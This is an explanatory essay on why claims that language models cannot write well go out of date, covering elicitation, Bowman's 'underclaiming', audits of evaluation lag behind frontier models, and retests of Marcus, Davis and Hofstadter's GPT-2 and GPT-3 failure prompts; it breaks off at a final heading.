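# How quickly claims about what language models cannot write go out of date, and what counts as human-level text

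## What a claim about a language model's limits says

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. People have long argued about whether these systems can write a funny joke, a coherent novel or a good short story. A limit claim is a statement that language models do not or cannot do something. Some limit claims are obsolete claims, meaning that they were true of the systems their authors tried but are false of the best systems now. For example, *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, reports that until recently large language models confidently gave the wrong number of r's in "strawberry".

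The claim "AI cannot write a good short story" leaves out which system it refers to, how long the story is, and whose standards define "good." These details determine whether the claim is true and how long it is likely to stay true. Specifying them takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, comes next. In Barolo's illustration, a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men" after the words "The study found that", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. It stops when the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length.

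How the software picks each token affects the prose. If it always takes the most probable token, the text is dull and repetitive, and the same request always gives the same text. If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it picks unlikely ones often enough to make the text incoherent. Most systems therefore use a setting called temperature, written τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 1.33 times as likely as "women". At τ = 0.5 that ratio grows to 1.78, and at τ = 2 it shrinks to 1.15. Lowering the temperature makes the text safer, while raising it makes the text more varied but less coherent. A short story from a language model is usually one of an enormous number that the same request could have produced.

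### What training adds and what a prompt adds

Developers first pre-train the network by running it over a very large collection of text and adjusting its parameters, or numerical weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a further-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors of Florida, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

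That further training is called post-training. Developers train the model on example answers, then on people's choices between alternative answers, and more recently on problems with checkable solutions. Post-training can matter more than a model's size. In an OpenAI experiment described in Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), labelers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

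In Lambert's "elicitation" view, post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. One of his examples is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers revised the post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged. He expects the view to hold only for lighter post-training, since developers now spend far more computation on this stage and it may add some of the ability itself. Post-training also doesn't draw out everything the base model can do. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which pretrained models were far better than people, and commercial post-training left part of that ability unused.

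A user can also change a model's output without any training by prompting it, which means giving it instructions and examples while its parameters stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on chosen texts. Someone who wants stories in a certain style can paste three examples into the prompt or fine-tune a model on three hundred. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes training on instructions as a way to "absorb" into the parameters what a user would otherwise have to spell out in a prompt.

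Adding examples to a prompt and including worked reasoning in those examples can both change a model's results substantially. Türkoğlu reports that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with some. Google's PaLM model went from 17.9% to 56.9% on mathematical word problems when the examples in its prompt included worked reasoning. Elicitation is the general term for everything people do to get a model's best performance, including choosing the prompt and examples, and providing tools, reasoning time and extra training.

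### The parts of a complete limit claim

Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, distinguish a loosely described capability, such as translating text, from what researchers call a task, which comes with data and a method of evaluation. "Write a good short story" is a loosely described capability. To make a testable claim about it, the speaker has to specify six things.

The first part of a claim about a language model's limits is the system. "AI" might mean a free chat assistant, a base model that few members of the public ever use, or the frontier model, meaning the most capable one publicly available at the time. The second part is the elicitation, which might be one line typed into a chat window or a long brief with samples and several rounds of revision. The third is the task, which needs a length as well as a genre because a model that can write 500 coherent words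 may not stay coherent for 8,000.

Claims about what models cannot write tend to be vaguest about the standard the writing must meet. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* shows what can happen when a standard is unstated. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their method did no better than random guessing because nothing in the task revealed the preference. A model may fail a critic's test for the same reason if the critic never says what makes a story good. The standard can also be too high to support the conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that humans would not meet either, and most people cannot write a story that a serious magazine would print.

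A claim about a model's limits depends on the judges as well as on the standard. Serrano and colleagues point out that results in translation may depend on which judges the researchers recruit, what those judges know, how the questions are worded and how much the work pays. There is no reason to expect fiction to be easier to judge. The claim also depends on its date, because the system behind a product name can change.

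One paragraph is enough for a critic to report most of what a reader needs to rerun a test, as Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, showed with an early test of GPT-3. Davis tested whether the model could tell sensible questions from nonsense, which it was supposed to answer with "Yo be real". He reported his prompt and the three examples he had added to help the model, and he said he was printing every question he had run with that prompt. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. When he ran some of the questions with another person's exact prompt, which did not offer "I don't know" as a reply, GPT-3 gave wrong answers where it had said "I don't know".

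With the parts filled in, the sentence about short stories becomes several claims. Here are five that a person might have in mind on 7 October 2026:

- Given a one-line request, a popular free assistant writes 1,000-word stories that adult readers choose less often than stories by creative-writing students, in blind pairwise comparison (the reader picks one of two texts without knowing who or what wrote them).
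- No public model can produce a 3,000-word story that the editors of a literary magazine would accept without knowing its origin, even with sample stories in the prompt, repeated revision and a person choosing the best of 100 drafts.
- The best public model, with one attempt at each of 100 different requests, misses that magazine's standard at least 90 times.
- No model that developers pre-train to predict text and post-train on people's ratings will ever write a story that a prize jury places above the year's best human work.
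- No machine can write a good short story, because a good story expresses a life that somebody has lived.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the free assistant loses to the students, but an editor picks the best of 100 machine drafts and the magazine accepts it. Then the claim about the free assistant is true, but the claim about the best of 100 drafts is false. The claim about single attempts may still be true, because 90 of the other drafts could be bad. Neither result settles the prediction about the prize jury. The claim about a lived life would not be disproved even if a machine produced, word for word, a story that critics had already admired under a human name.

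### Three strengths of claim

"This model fails" is a report of an observation. It needs the number of attempts and failures and the test conditions. A different result under the same conditions would refute it, but a better model released next year would not. The claim about the free assistant is of this kind, and if it is dated, it does not go out of date, though it may stop being interesting. The undated version, "AI writes worse stories than students", does go out of date, because readers take it to be about whatever system they have now.

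"Models built this way will fail" is a prediction that covers systems nobody has tested. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that even consistent failure by one model is far from sufficient evidence that no other model can do the task. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), on the use of models in social science, distinguishes several possible explanations for a failure. The task may be beyond any language model, or only beyond the one tested. The model may be capable but hindered by its post-training, or the researcher may have prompted it badly. Testing models of different sizes and families helps show whether the failure is specific to one model, and fine-tuning can get around interference from post-training. Supporting a prediction about a whole design requires ruling out the other explanations and explaining why the design produces the failure.

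A claim about a model's limits may go out of date even if it correctly explains the cause. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains that models had trouble with "strawberry" because they may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Models still work on tokens, yet Barolo puts the failure in the past. Similarly, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network. The proof doesn't cover a model that writes out intermediate steps, because that model makes many passes, and each one in theory extends what it can compute.

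Anyone who predicts that no text predictor will win over a prize jury should say in advance which models count as text predictors. One prize-winning story from such a model would refute the prediction. Without a definition, a defender of the prediction could always say that the winning model wasn't a text predictor.

The claim that no model could succeed even in principle is stronger still. No number of tests can establish it, so it needs a proof or an argument from what the words mean. If the standard concerns the text, a single success by any machine refutes the claim. If the standard concerns the author, as in the claim about a lived life, no text could count against it, and the dispute is about what "good" should mean. That dispute is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect that readers will find the stories poor.

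### Why a success and a failure count differently

If a model writes one good story without copying, it can write a good story, but one bad story shows much less, because a capable model can fail for many reasons. *Deflating Deflationism* sensibly argues that a failure is evidence of a missing ability only when no other explanation of the failure is equally good.

A model's failure often has explanations other than a lack of ability. Millière and Rathkopf recount a comparison in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen gave language models the same task with a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, including on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.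 Because the people had been better prepared, the first comparison could not settle whether its models lacked the ability.

The way a tester asks can also hide an ability. A model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" and still pick the wrong one when a prompt asks which is better English. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) therefore treats the probabilities as a measure of a model's competence and the prompted answer as a measure of its performance. Sampling settings can hide an ability too. A contributor to *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, noted that at temperature 0 a model can return the same wrong answer every time, even when sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one. Getting the same wrong answer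 a hundred times in this way is no stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than getting it once.

Anyone who blames a model's failure on poor elicitation is making a testable claim, and should produce a prompt that works. Otherwise, people could use the same excuse to dismiss any claim about a model's limits. When skilled people with good reason to succeed have tried many prompts, several models and some fine-tuning, and still have no good story to show, the best explanation is that the models lack the ability, though that conclusion is limited to the methods they tried.

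Successes also need careful interpretation. Serrano and colleagues compare a model tested on text from its training data to a student who saw the exam early. A fine story that closely follows one in the training data deserves the same suspicion. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that high scores do not by themselves establish an ability if a shallow shortcut could have produced them. People also share outputs selectively. Enthusiasts post the good ones, and the contributor to the GPT-3 discussion thought critics were even keener to post the bad ones.

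The most common mistake is to treat one success as a sign of reliability. Suppose a model writes an acceptable story on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one acceptable story in 100 drafts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An editor who reads all 100 will therefore probably find one, which refutes the claim that no public model can write an acceptable story. But a person who asks the same model for a single story will get an unacceptable one 99% of the time. One acceptable story in 100 drafts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If all 100 drafts fail, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. The editor's reading is also part of the elicitation, since someone had to recognise the one good draft.

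## How claims about limits go out of date

Suppose a critic wrote in 2024 that no public model could keep a 3,000-word story coherent, and suppose every model available then did fail, however people prompted it. In 2026 a company releases a better model that succeeds. The claim was correct when the critic wrote it, but it is now obsolete in the strict sense, because a newer model has made it false.

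People also call claims "out of date" in two other situations. In the first, the same model succeeds with better elicitation, as PaLM did on mathematical word problems once its prompt included worked reasoning. A claim that PaLM could not solve most of those problems would have been wrong from the start, while a claim about its score with examples that lacked the reasoning would still be true. In the second, a better model was already available and the author had not tried it. For example, a paper might test a cheap model and conclude that "AI" cannot diagnose a disease when the same company's stronger model could.

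An overturned claim is evidence of progress only if models had to improve to overturn it. If a better prompt or a model already on the market was enough, the claim was poorly tested. A list that mixes the two kinds makes progress look faster than it was.

### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman (2021) gave the first full statement of the problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, a natural language processing paper. He used the word "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that make the best current systems look much less capable than they are. His main example concerns SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017, Jia and Liang wrote a program that altered SQuAD examples to fool leading systems but not people. Bowman compared the best system from their study with two later ones using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely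 an answer matches the correct one.

| System | Year | Original examples | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet Ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the first altered set, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on that set than on the original examples, so the weaker claim that altering the text lowers scores still held. Bowman knew of no results from newer systems on this data, so the table shows the trend only up to 2019, not how the best systems of 2021 would have done.

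Researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it were still current. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen that used it to support a general statement about "current deep learning systems". Linzen's statement may still have been true, but its evidence came from systems with about twice the error of those available a year before he published.

Claims about limits go out of date partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pre-trained models at NAACL 2021, a major conference in the field. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. The sample is small, and a similar count at another conference later that year gave a lag of two years. Bowman accepts that researchers can have good reasons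 for using older models, such as reproducing an earlier effect. But newer models with almost the same interface were available, and the choice of model could change the conclusion completely. On the Winograd schemas, a small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Bowman observes that researchers tend to repeat successes on each new generation of models but rarely go back to failures. Someone who reviews the literature will therefore compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of older ones. Failures that become public benchmarks are partly an exception, because developers have a reason to announce the first good score. A critic's remark that machine stories are dull comes with no such benchmark, so people can repeat it for years without checking it.

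Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test's makers designed it to trick that model or a similar one. The last item matters because researchers sometimes build a test entirely from examples that a chosen model got wrong, so that model scores zero however capable it is. He also objected when people cited Bender and Koller's argument about meaning as if it predicted how well models would perform. He considered hype just as real a problem, but his worry about understating what models can do was partly practical. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who call it useless, including when they warn that it does harm.

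### A scale for comparing models of different ages

Bowman measured lag in years, which shows how old a model is but not how much weaker it is than its successors. Comparing models several years apart is difficult because a single benchmark (a standard test with fixed scoring) usually stops distinguishing between the best models within one to three years. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, 41 according to its *Overview*, in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

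The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark scores alone, without release dates or computing power. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

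How much a ten-point gain on the index raises a score depends on the test. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the size of each step on a capability scale depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so equal steps need not be equal gains in ability. That is a good reason not to call one model "7% more capable" than another. It matters less for working out how long ago the best model was at a given level, because any scale that keeps the models in the same order gives the same answer. But estimating that time by dividing a gap in scores by the average yearly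 rise assumes that the rise was steady.

A second weakness, which matters more for claims about writing, is that one general score hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* discusses a model that would rate 160 on mathematics and 155 overall. A model could similarly be better or worse at fiction than its general score suggests.

### How far behind the tested models are

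In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index to audit academic tests of language models. They collected 112,303 records dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. Of these, 18,574 met their criteria, chiefly that the paper tested a named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. A language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and the two authors coded a sample by hand to check it. They sorted the papers into five fields (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning) and "other". Creative writing was not one of the five, so applying the results to claims about fiction assumes that literary critics and scholars are no quicker to try new models than researchers in those fields.

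For each paper, they subtracted the index score of the highest-scoring model it tested from that of the best model publicly available on the day of the test. The median gap across the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so the median gap equals about eight to nine months of progress. At the slower average of 12.5 points a year from March 2023 to April 2026, it equals ten months.

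That figure depends on knowing when each test took place, but only 877 of the 4,757 papers with usable full text (18.4%) give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other assumptions, and separately examined the 746 papers that gave a test date and tested a model with an index score. The last column below converts each median to time at a rate of 14 to 15 points a year.

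| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in points | Approximate gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 12 to 13 months |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 10 to 11 months |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 8 to 9 months |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 6 to 7 months |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 3 months |
| Papers that state the test date | 3.52 | 3 months |

The papers that state dates give a result similar to that for the whole collection when a full year is assumed between test and publication. Perhaps many tests take place that early. In that case, the 180-day rule compares researchers' choices with models that did not exist when they ran their tests, and the headline figure is too high. The papers that state dates may also be unusual. Dates appear in 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers, and authors careful enough to report a date may be more likely to pick a recent model. Applying the 180-day rule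 to the same 746 papers would help separate these explanations. Until someone does that, 10.45 points is a poor measure of how old researchers' models were when they tested them. The typical gap was probably between three and nine months.

Readers may care more about the gap on the day a paper appears, since that is when they take its claims to be current. The first row of the table comes close to measuring this, because for nearly every paper it compares the tested model with the best one on the publication date, which the catalogue records. The typical paper was about a year behind by then. Guesses about test dates mainly affect how much of that year came before the test and how much came between the test and publication.

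The measured gap also depends on how the audit interprets "ChatGPT". Many papers use the name without giving a version, and the audit treats it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Excluding every paper with such a mention lowers the median gap from 10.45 to 7.49 points. If "ChatGPT" always meant the best OpenAI model available in the product at the time, the median would be 2.21 points, but that is unlikely because many users had only the free version.

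The gap also grew by 4.07 points for each later year of publication (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The best models improved about three times as fast as the gap grew, so the models in published papers also improved, but more slowly. The gap grew under every assumed delay in the table, by 1.83 to 6.03 points a year. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal papers and 2.91 for arXiv preprints, so where a claim appears gives some indication of how current it is.

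Testing an old model does little harm if the paper names the model and limits its conclusion to it. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class, and the odds of doing so rose by 23% with each year of publication. Such a broad conclusion may already be false when the paper appears, and if it is true, the next model release could make it false.

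Papers often omit the model's settings as well. Many recent models can spend extra time working through a problem before answering, and users can often turn this off. Among papers that tested models that can do this, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. The index gap doesn't reflect the settings a study used, because Epoch AI uses each model's best score across settings. A study that tests the newest model therefore has a gap of zero, even if its prompt is careless.

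The audit proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the exact model version, the dates of the tests, the tools, the prompting strategy and the number of runs. Journals would reject a paper outright if it left out any of three items: the exact version, the range of models the paper claims to describe, and whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences. A separate specification of the checklist makes the version and the test date compulsory instead, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two lists. The date should be compulsory, because without it nobody can tell whether a claim was false from the start or became false later.

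### The same pattern in medicine

A second study, confined to medicine, measured the age of models instead of their capability. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 records that named a model whose release could be dated, it counted the quarters between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

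Some of that rise would have happened whatever researchers did. When a developer stops updating a family of models, its newest model gets one quarter older every quarter, and any study that still uses it shows a longer lag. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the same mix of families as in 2023. Researchers' move to newer models offset about 56% of the drift. Among studies of families that developers had updated in 2024 or later, the lag still grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter, compared with 0.329 for all studies.

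This study groups records that say only "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5. That group has 2,070 records and a median lag of eight quarters, but some of the later studies in it may have used a much newer version of ChatGPT. The search also covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed models that authors named only in the body of the paper.

Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag to the choice of model rather than the length of the research, because trials of model families still in development lagged no more than other studies of those families. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison included only 22 trials and would leave out slow ones. A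 slow trial that began in 2023 with a then-current model would count as a trial of a discontinued family because it took so long.

### From an old model to a false claim

Neither study shows that negative findings about old models are wrong about new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests they audited, and they write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured what researchers tested and reported, not whether a newer model would have given a different result.

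The audit indirectly checks whether old models were responsible for many of the negative verdicts. If they were, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted this difference but did not find it. The difference was −0.29 points, opposite to the prediction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. This is only weak reassurance about the negative findings, because papers with negative verdicts may have set harder tasks, and the automatic labels for positive and negative agreed with the human coding slightly less well than the plan required. The predicted difference also appeared in papers from 2024 and in journals, while papers from 2025 onwards showed the reverse.

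Under the index formula, a claim that models usually fail a test can remain true even when a newer model is far ahead of the one tested. For example, the tested model might be at 140 on the index and the newer one at 150. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty of 145.4, the expected score rises from 25% to 72%, so the claim becomes false. If the difficulty is 170, the expected score rises only from about 0.2% to 1.5%, so the claim is still true.

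The reruns Bowman reported had similarly mixed results. DeBERTa almost eliminated BERT's failure on the Winograd schemas, while XLNet only reduced the damage from altered passages. Bowman chose these examples to illustrate his argument, so they can't show how often a rerun overturns a negative result. To find out, researchers would need to randomly sample old failures and test each on a current model, first with the original prompt and then with a better one.

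Old successes are therefore better evidence about today's models than old failures are. Today's best models can probably do what a 2023 model could, although a change in post-training sometimes damages an ability. A 2023 model's failure becomes weaker evidence about the best current models with each new generation, but it never becomes evidence that they succeed. How much it still counts depends on how close the old model came and whether anybody has tried again. A critic who found GPT-4's stories flat in 2023 was right about those stories, but we would have to read stories by the best models of October 2026 to know whether they are better.

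## What was said about machine text, and what became of it

A few claims about machine text became famous enough that people retested them on newer models. Most of the retests were informal, with a blogger or critic typing the old prompts into a newer model and posting the answers.

### Marcus on GPT-2

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, by having it continue the openings of simple sentences. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, he praised the model's grammar and its ability to stay on topic but found its content often absurd. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each, and it wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus wrote that the system "has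 no idea what it is talking about" and could not follow a simple sequence of events. Its accuracy on a small benchmark he made was about 20.6%.

Marcus traced the failures to how GPT-2 learned. It started with almost no built-in knowledge of grammar, objects, space or time, and was trained only to predict words. He argued that prediction is just one part of comprehension. Since so much text and computing power had produced such unreliable knowledge, he thought it was time to invest in different approaches.

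In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. He reported in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. It correctly counted three trophies and four cookies, and wrote that the person from Hamburg spoke fluent German. It still lost track of some keys the speaker had left in a pub. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each prompt to check that OpenAI hadn't added the published ones by hand.

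Luck probably doesn't explain the change. If 20.6% was typical of GPT-2 on such prompts, a model no better than GPT-2 would get five or more of the nine right only about 2% of the time. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander's next post, quotes Marcus agreeing that GPT-3 was "genuinely better" than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right. But Marcus saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

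So the proposed cause was the wrong explanation for why GPT-2 miscounted trophies. GPT-3 had no more built-in grammar than GPT-2, and it learned in largely the same way, with more text and over a hundred times as many parameters. The version Alexander tested had also gone through post-training, which complicates the comparison, but by his account the original GPT-3 had already solved many of the problems on Marcus's list. Nine prompts with one or two attempts each are too few to settle Marcus's broader complaint that such systems are unreliable.

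### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) printed six of GPT-3's failures on prompts about everyday life. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half and removing the top. In a third, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court.

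Marcus and Davis held that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". In their view, it wrote that the drinker died because sentences about death often follow sentences like the ones in the prompt. They acknowledged that GPT-3 answered correctly about the juice when the prompt was a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but argued that a user cannot know beforehand which wording will work.

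Their full log, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), makes some of the printed failures less convincing. It lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They ran most prompts at two settings. For the prompt about the table and the door, GPT-3's answer at one setting was to saw the door in half. At the other it was to take the table apart, which they marked as a success. A prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette also produced one success and one failure. For both prompts, the article includes only the failure.

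The choice of prompts also worked against the model. Marcus and Davis had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without recording them. They disclosed all this, called their totals "essentially meaningless", and asked other researchers not to measure progress with them.

In March 2022 Gary Smith, a sceptical writer, reran the table and lemonade prompts anyway and got sensible answers. GPT-3 also answered some of his own questions better than it had in January, and on 19 March it gave direct answers to a few it had dodged the day before. He concluded that OpenAI's contractors were writing the answers by hand. A blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), at first endorsed this idea, then withdrew it after OpenAI denied the practice and Smith said he had been mistaken. One reader asked GPT-3 one of Smith's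 questions several times and got several different answers, so some of the overnight improvement may have been chance.

Alexander tested the newer GPT-3 on the six published failures and scored it 4.5 out of 6. Four answers were clearly right, but the 2020 model had already answered two of those prompts, the table and the lemonade, correctly at its other setting.

This kind of retest has a more general problem. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that anyone who reruns only past failures can find improvement but never deterioration. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of six prompts well, and it once fails all six. A rerun will give at least four good answers about 34% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed.

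Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, 80 prompts excluding duplicates, on the version of GPT-3 current in June 2022. They marked 50% of the answers as successes, against 45% in 2020. The newer version rarely produced bizarre tangents, and its mistakes were subtler. It also got some things wrong that the older version had got right. For a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct total of seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022.

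Davis and Marcus called this a slight improvement, but there were too few tests to show even that. If the tests are treated as independent, the true change could be anywhere from about 9 points worse to 18 points better. Davis and Marcus also marked strictly, failing one answer because it advised a diner without a soup spoon to ask for a spoon or, if there was none, a fork or a straw. Still, 32 clear failures in 80 answers count against Alexander's statement that the next model corrects each of Marcus's examples within a year or two.

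The latest retest is from 2023, when *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. If the tester tried no others, the result cannot be luck. It is harder to rule out that the problems were in GPT-4's training data, because the prompts had been online for up to three years. Davis's list of his own tests, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, runs to July 2025 and includes no rerun of the 2020 prompts after June 2022. His later tests include mathematics problems, verse and pictures of bicycles.

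Marcus has kept his diagnosis. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, his reply to Alexander's second post, he answered the title's question with "Probably so." The psychologist Steven Pinker defended him on different grounds. Pinker regarded the prompts as experiments on whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, and he saw no reason for such experiments to stop at one fixed test. That is a fair description of a scientific question, but it makes the prompts much less useful as evidence about what future models will write. Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders, because they would still lack a model of the world. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article because the program had no way to represent what a person intends. People now use language models for both tasks.

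In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), Benjamin Todd disputes a possible defense of Marcus, that the newest systems succeed because developers have added what he asked for. Todd agrees that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do better because they can check their work. But he describes them as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. If that description is right, the cause Marcus and Davis proposed did not prevent success on their prompts. Either the networks picked up some model of the world from training or the prompts never required one, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

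### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 trick questions that have no sensible answer. Its answers included a world record of 18 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the English Channel, and the claim that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast.

Hofstadter printed nine such exchanges in an essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless", because in his view GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He blamed this on its having no concepts, only an enormous amount of absorbed text, and said it babbled where that text didn't help. He allowed that a system combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually recognise an absurd question.

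GPT-3 could already distinguish sense from nonsense to some extent. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* discusses a prompt that lets the model answer "Yo be real" to nonsense, and with that option GPT-3 rejected absurd questions. It was far from dependable, since Davis tested the same idea and found that it also rejected some meaningful questions. But a model that couldn't distinguish the two at all could not have done even that. Hofstadter's questions had looked like ordinary quiz questions, which are most likely to be followed by answers.

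The same discussion includes a report that the models behind ChatGPT get Hofstadter's examples right, though they still often make things up. One participant suggests that post-training helps because it favours "I don't know" over bluffing. If so, the prompt was part of the cause of the earlier errors, and developers later removed that part by training. The first ChatGPT worked only with text, so answering these questions didn't require sight or physical action. But the evidence is thin, and a good test would mix new absurd questions with odd but sensible ones.

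Hofstadter's general opinion of AI did change. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023), a post by the writer Gwern, highlights an interview of 29 June 2023 in which Hofstadter discussed the progress and dangers of these systems. Gwern adds that Hofstadter had been saying such things in private since at least 2014, so his 2022 essay may never have expressed his whole view. In that essay, Hofstadter wrote that the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

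### From no rhyme to too much

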